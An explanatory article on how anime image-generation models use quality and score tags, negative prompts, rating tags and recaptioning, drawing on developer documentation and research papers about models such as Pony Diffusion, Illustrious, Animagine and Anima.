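| bad quality | 8–20% | 12% |
| average quality | 20–60% | 40% |
| good quality | 60–82% | 22% |
| best quality | 82–92% | 10% |
| masterpiece | 92–100% | 8% |

"Masterpiece" therefore means roughly the most popular twelfth of the archive, which is a much lower bar than the word suggests.

Fixed score cut-offs are simpler, but they can link quality tags to sexual content. According to the Hugging Face page for Animagine XL 3.0, "masterpiece" is used for pictures with a score above 150 and "worst quality" for those below −5. According to the same page, prompting with "masterpiece" or "best quality" can produce sexual pictures by accident, because many high-scoring posts are sexual. Suppose a hypothetical archive holds 200 explicit pictures and 800 others, and 15% of the explicit ones but only 3% of the others score above 150. "Masterpiece" would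 then apply to 30 explicit pictures and 24 others, so 56% of the pictures with that tag would be explicit, compared with 20% of the archive.

AstraliteHeart reports that pictures of some characters get high scores regardless of how well they are drawn, and that a picture's age also affects its score. An older picture has had longer to collect votes, but it appeared when the site had fewer users. Scores also aren't comparable across sites. A score of 100 might be in the top 1% on one site and average on another.

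Park and colleagues also noticed that Danbooru's scores varied over time and between ratings, so they ranked pictures within a moving window instead of across the whole archive. A picture from 2012 is then compared with others from around that time. They don't give the width of the window or explain exactly how they handled ratings. In the invented archive, taking the top 8% of each group would give 16 explicit masterpieces and 64 others, which restores the explicit share to 20%. Replicate's *Animagine XL 3.1* describes a similar change, from fixed cut-offs to percentiles that take ratings into account.

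Ranking pictures within groups can't remove voters' preferences inside a group. If voters favor one character among the general-audience pictures of a given year, the "masterpiece" tag will still go disproportionately to pictures of that character.

For NoobAI, Laxhar Lab adjusted the scores by source and rating, because the training pictures came from both Danbooru and e621. But its developers also applied a time-based weighting so that the tags would follow users' preferences in recent years. Park and colleagues tried to take the date out of "masterpiece", whereas NoobAI's developers deliberately put recent taste into it. The tags also cover different shares of the pictures:

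| Model | "Masterpiece" | "Worst quality" |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | top 8% | bottom 8% |
| Animagine XL 3.1 | top 5% | bottom 10% |
| NoobAI-XL 1.0 | top 5% | bottom 30% |

Putting "worst quality" in NoobAI's negative prompt steers the model's output away from nearly a third of its training pictures, many of which must be unremarkable rather than bad.

### Score_9 and the Pony V6 error

Early Pony models used booru scores directly. For later ones, AstraliteHeart wanted labels that followed quality more closely, and built them in four steps:

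1. AstraliteHeart used booru scores to pick about 20,000 pictures of widely varying quality, including sketches, 3D images and semi-realistic art.
2. AstraliteHeart then rated every one of them by hand from 1 to 5, which took weeks.
3. A small network learned to predict these ratings from CLIP's vector for each picture.
4. That network, the aesthetic scorer, rated all the other pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program turned the ratings into tags such as "score_9".

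CLIP already associates some pictures with words like "masterpiece", which are common in web captions. But AstraliteHeart found CLIP unreliable on ponies and cartoon animals, so the scorer also needed human ratings. AstraliteHeart provided all of them, so "score_9" stands for AstraliteHeart's taste, as far as the scorer could predict it from CLIP's vectors.

In Pony V5, each picture had a single score tag. For V6, AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to ask for anything rated 0.8 or higher, while "score_8" covered only the range from 0.8 to 0.9. The labels therefore became longer:

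| Rating | Label in V6 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | score_9, then score_8_up, score_7_up and so on down to score_4_up (six tags) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | score_8, then score_7_up and so on down to score_4_up (five tags) |

Each "up" tag was meant to work separately, but the model learned to link good pictures to the whole string of tags. Every top-rated picture had the same six tags in the same order, so learning the string reduced the model's error just as well as learning each tag separately. In these two labels, "score_8_up" appears only alongside "score_9", so nothing in the training text indicated that it had a broader intended meaning.

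AstraliteHeart compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. The model likewise produced the right result from the wrong cue. Training took about three months, and AstraliteHeart noticed the error only after the midpoint. Switching to shorter tags at that stage had a weaker effect, so the long labels stayed.

Typing "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect than using the full string, according to *Pony Diffusion V6*, the model's official page. Most people paste all six tags at the start of every prompt or use software that adds them. The string takes up about 34 of the 75 tokens that CLIP's text encoder accepts at once. Randomly dropping individual score tags during training would probably have prevented this dependence on the full string, because the model would have had to learn to use each tag on its own.

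The labels also stopped at 4, because training on worse pictures would have cost much more. The model never learned a label for those pictures, so putting "score_4" in the negative prompt doesn't steer it away from them.

### Why score tags weakened in V7

AstraliteHeart planned to correct the labels in V7, whose recommended prompts contain a single score tag. But the Hugging Face page *Pony V7* warns that score tags are much weaker than in V6 and that "score_9" won't necessarily improve the picture. AstraliteHeart links this to prompt locking, in which other words in the prompt determine the style so strongly that the score tag can't change it.

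The switch from CLIP to T5 may have contributed in another way. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, AstraliteHeart notes that SDXL encodes prompts with the same version of CLIP that the scorer uses for pictures, and suggests that this helps the model connect the labels with what they describe. V7 uses T5 instead, so it no longer shares an encoder with the scorer. But it's unclear how much this matters for "score_9", because the developer invented the tag and CLIP is unlikely to have learned it from web captions.

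Before training V7, AstraliteHeart also looked for a better scorer. Civitai's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* describes tests of newer CLIP models and of vision transformers trained without captions. The vision transformers picked up the wrong features. After AstraliteHeart gave similar ratings to a few very different pictures that shared a pose, these models rated that pose highly whatever else was in the picture. Adding more ratings fixed one such case, but then another appeared. OpenAI's old CLIP model gave the best results, even though newer ones beat it on standard tests. AstraliteHeart suspects this is because the old model's training data was more varied. The final scorer was also trained on 10,000 more human ratings, chosen mainly to cover realistic photographs.

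CLIP's measure of how good a picture looks still differs from human judgment. AstraliteHeart calls this "reward hacking", meaning getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and considers CLIP one of the main causes of the odd contrast and plastic-looking shading in early AI pictures. A scorer built on CLIP can rate such pictures highly, and a model trained on those ratings then associates "score_9" with plastic shading as well as good drawing. Twenty thousand human ratings can correct a flaw in CLIP's scoring only if the rater happened to include examples of it.

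### Optional quality tags in Anima

Anima uses two sets of quality tags. The tags from "masterpiece" to "worst quality" are based on human scores, and those from "score_9" to "score_1" come from Pony V7's scorer. Anima's developers recommend starting a prompt with "masterpiece, best quality, score_7, safe", which uses score_7 rather than the top rating, score_9.

Some users didn't want the Pony tags at all. On the model's forum, shiboishi objected in *Pony scoring system concerns* that the tags overpower artists' styles and bring back the look users call "AI slop". If good anatomy appears mainly in pictures tagged "score_9", users can't get the anatomy without the look. A developer replied that training drops the quality tags at random half the time, which makes them optional.

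Because dropout removes quality tags regardless of how good a picture is, the pictures left without them have the same mix of good and bad as the whole dataset. A prompt with no quality tag should therefore give a picture of ordinary quality. Anima's developers do describe the base model's default style as very plain, especially without quality or artist tags. In Pony V6, by contrast, every training picture had a score label, so a prompt without one is unlike any of the model's training text.

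In *Potential selection bias in the dataset scoring pipeline (ai-generated tag behavior)*, VOIDER reported tests in which both Pony V7's scorer and another program, Waifu Scorer, rated AI-looking pictures higher than comparable ones without that look. VOIDER was concerned that if Anima's developers had used such a scorer to choose pictures, they would have kept too many AI-looking ones. The developer answered that the scorer had only labeled pictures already in the dataset, and that a check had found just 230 with the tag "ai-generated".

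VOIDER then argued that dropout makes this worse, because the model also sees highly rated AI pictures without their score tags and so learns their look as a default. But those pictures would affect the default just as much if nobody had scored them. Keeping their tags every time would tie the look more closely to "score_9", but it would also make the tags necessary again. VOIDER argues more convincingly that you can't tell from 230 tagged pictures how many untagged ones got in.

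Other users got different results when they tested the tags. One user found that putting "score_9" in the negative prompt made pictures look less plastic, although hands and feet were as bad as before, while another saw little effect. VOIDER suggested retraining the model on the same pictures without any tags from the scorers, which would be a much better test than comparing a few prompts.

A second version of the model, Anima Aesthetic, avoids the problem because its developers fine-tuned it only on high-quality pictures and removed all the quality tags from their captions. ComfyUI Wiki reported its release in July 2026. Adding "masterpiece, best quality" to a prompt does no harm in this version, but the developers advise against score tags because they "can push it too hard into slop territory". The model already produces good quality by default, so adding a score tag exaggerates the other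 traits associated with that tag.

Park and colleagues decided against this kind of tuning for Illustrious. They argue that fitting a model to human preferences makes its pictures less varied and further fine-tuning harder, because whoever trains it next has to undo the preference first. Anima's developers seem to accept the second point, since they recommend training adapters on the plain version.

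### Other scorers and scales

Developers who use photographs face the same choices. *oboro* (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained from scratch on about 10 million copyright-cleared photographs. Its developers rated the photographs with Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, a program that scores images from 1 to 10. Photographs that scored 6 or more, roughly the top 3%, got the tag "excellent score". Those from 5.2 to 6 got "good score", and those from 4 to 5.2 "average score". After looking at random samples, the developers discarded the roughly 20% that scored below 4.

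The lowest tag oboro was trained on is "average score", so it has no label for bad pictures. Mizutani and colleagues still suggest putting a "low quality" tag in the negative prompt. Their sample prompt ends in "best quality, highly detailed", neither of which is a trained tag. T5 may encode those phrases similarly enough to "excellent score" for them to help, but Mizutani and colleagues report no test of this.

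Some developers, including Anima's, use both votes and a scorer. NoobAI's Hugging Face page lists tags based on popularity, as well as "very awa" for the 5% of pictures that Waifu Scorer rated highest. Hugging Face's *Animagine XL 4.0* lists a scale from "high score" to "low score". NovelAI has one scale for quality, from "best quality" to "worst quality", and another for looks, from "very aesthetic" to "very displeasing". In principle, separate scales let a user ask for a carefully drawn picture of something ugly.

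NovelAI's website adds these tags to every prompt by default without showing them in the prompt box, so many users never type them. According to NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle*, the added tags were "masterpiece, best quality" for the first models and are "very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text" for the V5 models. The company warns that the setting may bias pictures towards anime characters, as one would expect if voters mostly favored pictures of characters. NovelAI's *Tutorial* on art styles suggests turning the setting off when asking for a particular style.

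### How complaints became negative prompts

Danbooru bans opinions in tags but allows tags for visible mistakes. *Danbooru2021* mentions the tags "bad_feet" and "bad_anatomy" for errors such as drawing a figure with two left feet. Taggers also use "lowres" for small images and "jpeg artifacts" for the smudges that file compression leaves. These tags help people find or avoid flawed pictures. They also give a model the labeled examples of flaws that make negative prompts work.

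NovelAI offered ready-made negative prompts with its first anime models. Its *Undesired Content* page lists one that begins "lowres, bad anatomy, bad hands, text, error, missing fingers" and continues with more faults, three quality tags, and marks such as "signature" and "watermark". Animagine XL 3.0's page later recommended the same list, with "nsfw" added at the start and "artist name" at the end. In 2026, Chenkin Lab's *ChenkinNoob XL V0.5* still recommends "bad hands, mutated hands", and *Raejin Anima*, a fine-tune of Anima, still recommends "bad anatomy, bad hands". Anima's own developers suggest a negative prompt with no anatomy words.

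Copying a negative prompt from one model to another can change its meaning. Both older lists include "normal quality", which in Animagine XL 3.0 covers pictures with scores from 0 to 25. These pictures are less popular rather than bad, so the negative prompt favors popular subjects as well as better drawing. NovelAI has revised its lists repeatedly. One for its first furry model included "what has science done" and "where is your god now", which look like taggers' reactions to disturbing pictures. The general lists for V4.5 leave out "bad anatomy", although the list for pictures of people keeps it.

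Users' negative prompts show what they most want to avoid. *Civiverse* (2024), a study of prompts on Civitai, found that many negative prompts described malformed bodies, with words such as "missing", "double" and "misaligned". Others named nudity, low resolution or compression artifacts.

There is reasonable evidence that negative prompts can improve pictures in general. Ogezi and Shi (2024), in *Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation*, trained a language model to write them and raised the Inception Score by 25% over other approaches. That score measures how varied the pictures are and how easily a classifier recognizes them, so a sixth finger wouldn't necessarily lower it. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) reports better pictures with a stock list that includes "worst quality" and "bad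 anatomy". The paper uses a new method to apply the list because ordinary guidance made pictures from these very fast one-step models worse.

The exact words may matter less than users think. *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* (2024) replaced a list of complaints such as "oversaturated" and "pixelated" with five alternatives written by GPT-4, and found no obvious difference. Any list of complaints might push a model towards polished pictures in much the same way. However, the paper used an image generator to guide the creation of other things, such as 3D objects, so the result may not carry over to ordinary pictures.

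A negative prompt that works once can also fail the next time. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) found that success depends on the prompt and the random starting noise. For "a cat and a dog", the user in its example tried several negative prompts before noticing that the model kept drawing brown things, then settled on "brown" and "ugly". NovelAI similarly suggests that if "freckles" produces strange marks, adding "tattoo" to the negative prompt may remove the marks and keep the freckles.

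None of these experiments tested whether "bad anatomy" reduces anatomical errors in a model trained on Danbooru tags. The effect is likely to be modest, because the tag mostly marks mistakes by human artists, such as an arm that is too long, while image generators also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as fusing two hands. Taggers will also have missed many bad hands, so some untagged pictures contain them. Pony V6 sometimes adds fake signatures that are also hard to remove, even with a negative prompt. Its official page attributes this to a training issue.

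Bad anatomy is also hard to measure. *We Still See Broken Limbs* (Kas, 2026) reports that generators such as SDXL and Flux still often produce distorted limbs and malformed hands, and that models used to judge pictures can miss even severe errors. People judge anatomy reliably, so a convincing test of the stock lists would need human raters to count errors in images generated with and without the lists.

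### Rating tags as a safety control

Danbooru users rate every picture for how sexual or violent it is, and developers include the rating in the training text. The current ratings are "general", "sensitive", "questionable" and "explicit". These become "safe", "sensitive", "nsfw" and "explicit" in Animagine XL 3.1, and Anima uses the same four words. Illustrious keeps "general", while Pony V6 uses "rating_safe", "rating_questionable" and "rating_explicit".

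Rating tags are useful because a prompt without one can easily produce a sexual picture if nothing else in it suggests a rating. About a third of Pony V6's 2.6 million training pictures were safe, a third questionable and a third explicit. Quality tags can add to the risk, as they do in Animagine XL 3.0. Its page recommends putting "rating: general" in the prompt and "nsfw" and "rating: sensitive" in the negative prompt. Anima's developers also warn of "undesired content", especially with short prompts, and recommend adding safety tags and more detail.

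Rating tags have an advantage over most others because every picture on the site has one. A picture without a "ribbon" tag may still contain a ribbon, but a model trained on complete ratings can learn both what "general" pictures contain and what they lack. Dropping ratings at random would lose some of that advantage, which supports Park and colleagues' rule of never dropping provocative tags.

This approach requires the model to learn sexual content well. Park and colleagues wanted it to recognize these concepts with complete accuracy, but the same training lets anyone who types the words produce the content easily. Rating tags therefore help people avoid explicit pictures but don't stop anyone from making them deliberately. Park and colleagues also released "Guided" variants of Illustrious, which use a method for adjusting single concepts in a finished model, though they note that typing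 "general" is simpler.

A company that runs its own website can add a rating tag to its users' prompts. NovelAI's quality setting, for example, adds "rating:general" to prompts for the Curated versions of V4 and V4.5, but not the Full versions. Someone who downloads an open model can leave the tag out.

There is little evidence on how well rating tags work. Neither Park and colleagues nor the developers of Animagine and Anima report how often the tags fail. To measure this, researchers would have to generate thousands of pictures from the same prompts and starting noise, with and without the tag, and have people rate the results. Training one model with rating dropout and another without it would show how much the rule against dropping these tags helps.

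Differences in wording could also affect the results. In older copies of Danbooru, which had only three ratings, "safe" covered everything that wasn't questionable or explicit. In Animagine XL 3.1 it covers only "general", so pictures now rated "sensitive" no longer count as safe. Punctuation may matter too. A Hugging Face user points out in *Request to add a note regarding prompt tokenization* that Anima's text encoder has single tokens for a comma followed directly by a letter. Typing "score_7,safe" without a space may therefore give the model different tokens from the ones it learned for "safe".

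## When machines write the captions

Developers can replace the text that people attached to a picture. In recaptioning, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and outputs text, writes a new caption for each training picture, and the image generator learns from those captions. These captions can mention the lighting, the background and which girl has the sword. But the generator then learns what words mean from how the captioning model used them, including its mistakes.

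### The DALL-E 3 captioner

Recaptioning became standard practice after OpenAI used it for DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) report that web captions usually omit background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, and any writing in the picture. The alt text for one photograph of a bathtub begins "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" and doesn't describe the picture.

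Their captioner is a language model with one extra input, a vector from CLIP that summarizes the picture. In simplified form, training maximizes

sum over j of log P(tⱼ | earlier tokens, F(i))

where tⱼ is the next token of the caption and F(i) is the CLIP vector for picture i. OpenAI's team built the captions in four steps:

1. They trained the captioner on pictures with existing captions. It wrote good captions but tended to leave out details, as the captions it had learned from did.
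2. They trained it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject. This version wrote "short synthetic captions".
3. They trained another version on long descriptions that also covered the surroundings, style, colors and any writing. This one wrote "descriptive synthetic captions".
4. They ran both versions on every picture in the dataset.

The descriptive caption for the bathtub adds three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant. For another picture, the short caption mentions a jar of rhubarb liqueur, while the descriptive one describes pieces of rhubarb waiting to be pickled, so at least one of the two must be a guess.

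To measure the effect, Betker and colleagues trained identical image generators on the same pictures. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions and one used 95% descriptive ones. Each then drew 50,000 pictures, and CLIP measured how well they matched a text:

CLIP score = 100 × cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the text's vector

The generators trained on synthetic captions scored only slightly higher when the test text was the original caption, with all the results between about 26 and 27 points. The gap was clearer when the test text was a descriptive synthetic caption, on a chart that runs from about 31 to 33.5. The first test is fairer because in the second, the same captioner wrote the test text and the training text, which favors the synthetic captions.

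The team also tried different blends of synthetic and original captions. A mix with 65% synthetic captions fell so far behind that they dropped it midway. Among 80%, 90% and 95%, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave better results, and DALL-E 3 trained on 95%. The other 5% were original human captions, whose varied punctuation, length and capitalization make the model less likely to depend on quirks in the captioner's writing. If every training caption began with a space, for example, the model would work badly on prompts that didn't.

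DALL-E 3 drew 70.4% of a set of short test prompts correctly and DALL-E 2 drew 49.0%, as scored by a version of GPT-4 that could view images. Betker and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to the captions, since DALL-E 3 had many other improvements.

### Captioning errors that reach the generator

DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath", and its developers attribute this to the captioner, which was unreliable at stating positions. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner also often made up a genus and species, even when the correct ones were written on the page. DALL-E 3 in turn had trouble with specific names, such as that of the plant *Arum dioscoridis*. But the team had taken care to include prominent text from the images in the captions, and DALL-E 3 could put words in its pictures, though often with missing or extra letters.

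*Precision or Recall?* (2024) compares how errors and omissions in captions affect image generators by training them on captions that vary in precision (how much of the caption is true of the picture) and recall (how much of the picture the caption covers). Both affected how well the generated images matched the prompt, but precision mattered more. This makes sense because a false statement connects a word to the wrong thing, while an omission only leaves the generator with one fewer example. If the result also holds for tags, it favors Danbooru, whose tags are mostly correct but often missing.

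Recaptioning can also lose names that people supplied correctly. A captioner may describe "a woman in a wheat field" where the alt text named her. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a compromise based on CLIP's score for how well the web text matches the picture. The developers keep high-scoring text and replace low-scoring text. For scores from 0.30 to 0.65, they give the captioner both the picture and the old text, so that it can keep the names while describing what the picture shows. Danbooru's character tags can supply names in the same way.

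### Stock openings

Captioning models also use some phrases especially often. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the text of several public sets of machine-written captions. They made seven comparisons across five image sources, each between their own captions and another group's for the same pictures. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, though the text statistics are simple counts that others can repeat.

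One count covers captions that begin with a stock phrase such as "The image shows". Another covers captions that begin with one of the 100 most common five-word openings. The last column repeats the second count after removing articles and words such as "image" and "shows".

| Caption set | Stock opening | Begins with one of the 100 commonest strings | Same, without stock words |
|---|---|---|---|
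| PixelProse (Conceptual 12M pictures) | 100% | 65% | 8% |
| PD12M's own captions | nearly 100% | 91% | 43% |
| Danbooru-Florence | 77% | 99% | 61% |
| Recap-DataComp | 0.4% | 28% | 18% |
| Oh and colleagues' captions for Danbooru | 2% | 4% | 2% |

PixelProse's captions have stock openings because its developers instructed the captioner to begin with "This image displays:". The rest of each caption is reasonably varied. Repetition is a more serious problem in Danbooru-Florence, a set of captions that the model Florence-2 wrote for Danbooru pictures. Even without the stock words, 61% of its captions begin in one of 100 ways.

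People rarely start a prompt with "The image shows". Betker and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a generator trained only on captions that start this way could respond less well to ordinary prompts. Oh and colleagues didn't train such a generator, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer can delete a fixed opening with a short program, but that wouldn't work for repetition in the description itself.

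### Changing only the instruction

The audit also measured how much checkable information the captions contain:

1. A program cut each caption to its first 64 words.
2. A language model listed the separate visual claims in those words, such as an object, a color, a count or a kind of lighting, without seeing the picture.
3. Each claim became a question about whether the picture supported it.
4. Two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, answered the questions from the picture alone with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

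In four comparisons, each on a different image source, Oh and colleagues' captions had 3.4 to 6.4 more supported claims than the alternative captions. Most of the alternative sets averaged only 40 to 51 words per caption, too few to fill the 64-word window, and they came from different captioners. A second experiment is more informative because it used the same captioner and pictures and changed only the instruction. The plain instruction was to write a detailed caption, as descriptive as possible. The other was to start with the main subject or action, then move on to clothing, props, surroundings, lighting and camera framing, and to describe the scene directly instead of commenting on a photograph.

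The ranges in the table give the two judges' results.

| Pictures | Instruction | Supported claims per caption | Unsupported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual 12M | Plain | 10.6–11.0 | 2.2–4.5% |
| Conceptual 12M | Main subject first | 13.8–14.6 | 3.0–6.6% |
| DataComp | Plain | 10.1–10.6 | 2.6–5.7% |
| DataComp | Main subject first | 13.1–13.9 | 3.6–8.0% |

The new instruction added 3.0 to 3.6 supported claims per caption, but it also slightly raised the share of claims that the pictures didn't support. For the Conceptual 12M pictures, the plain captions averaged 328 words and the new ones 187, and the audit covered only the first 64 words of each. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving information to the front. That is still useful when an encoder accepts little text, and nearly all of these captions exceed CLIP's limit.

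The plain captions also repeated words and phrases that the count of stock openings did not cover. Of the plain captions for the Conceptual 12M pictures, 93% contained "this is", 86% "overall" and 39% "vibrant". More than half contained "likely", which is natural in a comment on a photograph but odd in a request for one. Removing only "The image shows" would leave all of these in the training text.

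One judge came from the same model family as the captioner, but Gemma 4, which didn't, ranked the caption sets in the same order. Seven volunteers also checked a sample of claims without knowing where the claims came from. Each judge agreed with the volunteers on about 85% of the 43 claims that had a settled human answer. The volunteers rejected no claims in their 111 answers about Oh and colleagues' captions, but did so in 15% of their 39 answers about PixelProse's. This supports the ranking, though the sample is small.

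Counting is still a weak point. In Oh and colleagues' captions, 11% to 18% of the claims about number were unsupported by the pictures, compared with 3% to 5% of the claims about objects. When people write only "cats" for a picture of six cats, a captioner can add the number, but it sometimes gets it wrong.

### Invented objects and gender

Longer descriptions give a captioner more chances to be wrong. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares human captions for the COCO photographs with three sets that language models have enriched. The human captions are the standard of comparison, so they score zero for errors.

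| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Objects mentioned | Captions with an invented object | Captions with the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (people) | 11 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 45% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| FuseCap | 40 | 59% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 62% | 20.7% | 2.5% |

A fifth of ShareGPT4V's captions mention something that isn't in the image. This is partly because the captions are long, and a single error is enough for a caption to be counted. But the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image is also higher in ShareGPT4V (5.7%) than in CapsFusion (2.2%). These captions date from 2023 and 2024. The low rates of unsupported claims in the 2026 audit suggest that newer captioners make fewer such errors, although the two studies measured errors differently.

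The enriched captions also described men and women less evenly. ShareGPT4V's captions were more likely to mention a visible handbag when the picture showed a man, perhaps because a handbag is less expected there, much as people specify "female mechanic". Hirota and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from the rest of the caption, and it was more accurate on ShareGPT4V's captions than on people's. They then trained new captioning models, but no image generators, on each set of captions and found that the new models inherited the problems and usually made them worse.

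For *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (2025), Brack, Katakol and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million pictures in the same order, changing only the captions. They then prompted each version for images of people in 150 occupations. With machine-written captions, the share of men in the generated images closely followed their share in the training pictures. With the original web captions, the share changed less from that of the starting model, and the researchers point out that those captions mention men less often.

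This fits what Seshadri and colleagues found. A captioner that states gender equally often for men and women removes the distortion from people's captioning habits, but not any imbalance in the pictures. Brack and colleagues also note that the model trained on web captions didn't simply match the gender ratio in its captions, so other factors must play a part.

### How long a caption should be

The same experiment tested caption length. The researchers took more than 1,000 very short prompts and used GPT-4o to write three longer versions of each. Each trained model generated ten images per prompt, and automatic scorers rated how well the images matched the text and how attractive they looked.

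Captions from stronger captioners made the pictures follow prompts better, but the noisy web captions produced the most attractive pictures overall. The difference was greatest for short prompts. A model trained only on dense captions produced a set of similar pictures for "fog rolling into New York City", and short prompts often led to plain gray backgrounds. The dense captions described nearly everything in each picture, so the model had little training in filling in details that a prompt left out. Tag dropout addresses the same problem for long tag lists.

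The best results came from giving each picture a caption of random length. This model followed prompts best and recovered much of the lost attractiveness and variety. Other kinds of variety helped less:

- Giving each picture a new caption on every pass through the data made pictures slightly more attractive but less faithful to the prompt.
- Having the captioner write as one of 20 personas, such as a photographer or a biologist, greatly reduced how well the model followed prompts.

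The persona result is a reason to be wary of varying captions for the sake of variety. A caption written as a biologist may focus on the species of tree behind a couple, which a user is unlikely to ask for. For their other captions, the researchers had already aimed at users' language. According to the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, they requested a description that could serve as a prompt for an image generator.

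Zeng and colleagues recommended something different. They trained generators on mixtures of one-sentence and paragraph-long captions, then tested them on GenEval's short prompts, both as written and as expanded by a language model.

| Share of long captions in training | Score on short prompts | Score on expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
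| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on short prompts, but 0.49 when the researchers repeated each prompt 12 times. Repetition adds no information, so the model could evidently draw what the prompts described, and much of the failure must have come from how short they were.

Zeng and colleagues therefore use only long captions and expand every prompt. That works if the developer controls the software that users type into. Someone who releases an open model can't be sure that people will expand their prompts, so a mixture of lengths is safer. In the table, making 20% of the captions long didn't lower the score on short prompts, and it raised the score on expanded ones.

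Newer datasets often include captions of several lengths. For *GPIC* (2026), a large collection of freely usable pictures, a vision-language model wrote short, medium and long captions as well as unordered lists of keywords. Short and medium captions make up 90% of the total. The keyword lists look like booru tags, but no community has agreed on what each word covers.

### Pony V7's one caption per picture

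Pony V7 was trained without such a mixture. AstraliteHeart fine-tuned a vision-language model from the InternVL family to caption the training pictures, about 10 million chosen from more than 30 million. According to *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the captioner worked decently but was hard to run at that scale. Each picture got only one caption, and AstraliteHeart prioritized extremely descriptive ones. The developer believes this contributed to V7's unstable prompt adherence, meaning the model follows some prompts well and others badly. Pony V6 had captions for only about half its pictures and was also trained on tags, so its training included more short, list-like text.

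The explanation is plausible, given how poorly Zeng and colleagues' model handled short prompts after training only on long captions. But it's a developer's judgment about one model that also had a new encoder and base. AstraliteHeart's experiments with more varied captions did little to reduce prompt locking, the related problem in which a word like "portrait" forces a style.

The number of captions may also have mattered less than their length. Brack and colleagues trained their best model on a single caption per picture, and only the length varied from one picture to the next. V7 could have had the same variety in length without any extra captions.

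Several captions per picture may help more when a model trains on each picture many times. Zeng and colleagues cut one dataset from 13.7 million pictures to 400,000, so the model trained on each picture about 640 times. They found little loss in performance, especially with five captions per picture. Brack and colleagues saw no benefit from changing captions, but they mostly trained for only four passes. They still found no benefit when they tested smaller datasets, so the evidence is mixed.

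AstraliteHeart has since switched to captions from Google's Gemini, using several of different lengths for each picture. The developer says Gemini is better at reading text in pictures and is "surprisingly relaxed" about what it will describe. A captioner that refuses to describe sexual or violent pictures would leave those in an archive like Danbooru with vague captions or none.

### Turning tags into sentences

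A general captioner can describe a girl with bat wings but may not identify her as Remilia Scarlet. The picture's Danbooru tags include her name, but if there are two girls, the tags don't indicate which one has the wings. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), an early paper on recaptioning, suggested tuning captioners to describe narrow areas such as hairstyles in detail. A developer can supply much of that detail without further training by giving the captioner the picture's booru tags.

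Oh and colleagues had a model caption about 11.3 million Danbooru pictures. The model received each picture with its rating and general, character and copyright tags. They instructed it to treat the tags as "grounding anchors" and weave them into natural prose. If the data included a confirmed character, the caption had to open with the character's name. For a character with several outfits, the model should use the most specific name that matched the picture. If there was no confirmed name, it had to describe the figure without guessing one.

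This should prevent many of the invented names that troubled DALL-E 3. In the captioner's first 64 words, the Qwen judge found an average of 12.7 supported claims, compared with 6.4 in Danbooru-Florence's shorter captions. The share of unsupported claims was 5.8%, compared with 21.7%. But Oh and colleagues also used a much newer captioner and a different instruction, and they didn't caption the same pictures without tags, so their results can't show how much the tags helped.

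Some information still gets lost. The list of inputs doesn't include artist tags, so a generator trained only on these captions would have little chance to learn artists' names. A captioner may also replace a tag's exact wording. If 1,000 pictures have the tag "two side up" and the captioner writes "pigtails" for 400 of them, only 600 captions are left with the exact phrase, and "pigtails" covers two styles that Danbooru's taggers had tagged separately. As a result, prompts in plain English may work better and prompts copied from the Danbooru wiki may work less well.

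CircleStone Labs, which made Anima with the software company Comfy Org, avoided this choice by training the model on tags, sentences and combinations of both. Users can mix the two in any order, for example by starting with quality tags and an artist's name and then describing the scene. The tags keep their community definitions, and users can add sentences to specify details such as which character is holding a sword.

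Tags are in lowercase, while names in sentences take normal capitalization. An artist's name needs an @ in front of it, or it has very little effect. The @ prevents ambiguity, as qualifiers such as "(medium)" do on Danbooru, by distinguishing an artist called "big chungus" from the cartoon rabbit of that name.

Anima's training text also keeps some of the words people originally attached to pictures. Captions for non-anime pictures begin with a line naming the dataset, "ye-pop" or "deviantart". The next line may give the web page's alt text or the artist's title, and a description follows. For example, the caption for a picture of a dragon can include both the title "Flame" and a sentence about the dragon's glowing eyes and black horns.

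CircleStone Labs recommends at least two sentences for an Anima prompt without tags and warns that very short ones can give unexpected results. A prompt that names several characters should also describe each one's appearance, because the model can confuse them if it gets only their names. Comfy Org credits Anima's text encoder with strong language understanding, but this advice suggests that the model still relies on visible traits to tell characters apart. Neither developer has published a comparison of tags, sentences and mixtures of the two on the same requests, so users have to find out by trial which form works best.

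## What this means for specifying intended behaviour

Someone who types a prompt has a range of pictures in mind and would be happy with any of them. The model draws pictures like those that taggers or captioners described in the same words. Yeh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TIPO*, which describes a program for expanding prompts, state the problem as finding the prompt p that minimizes

d(P(x | p), I)

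Here P(x | p) is the probability of each picture x given the prompt p, I is the distribution of pictures the user intends, and d is some measure of the distance between the two distributions.

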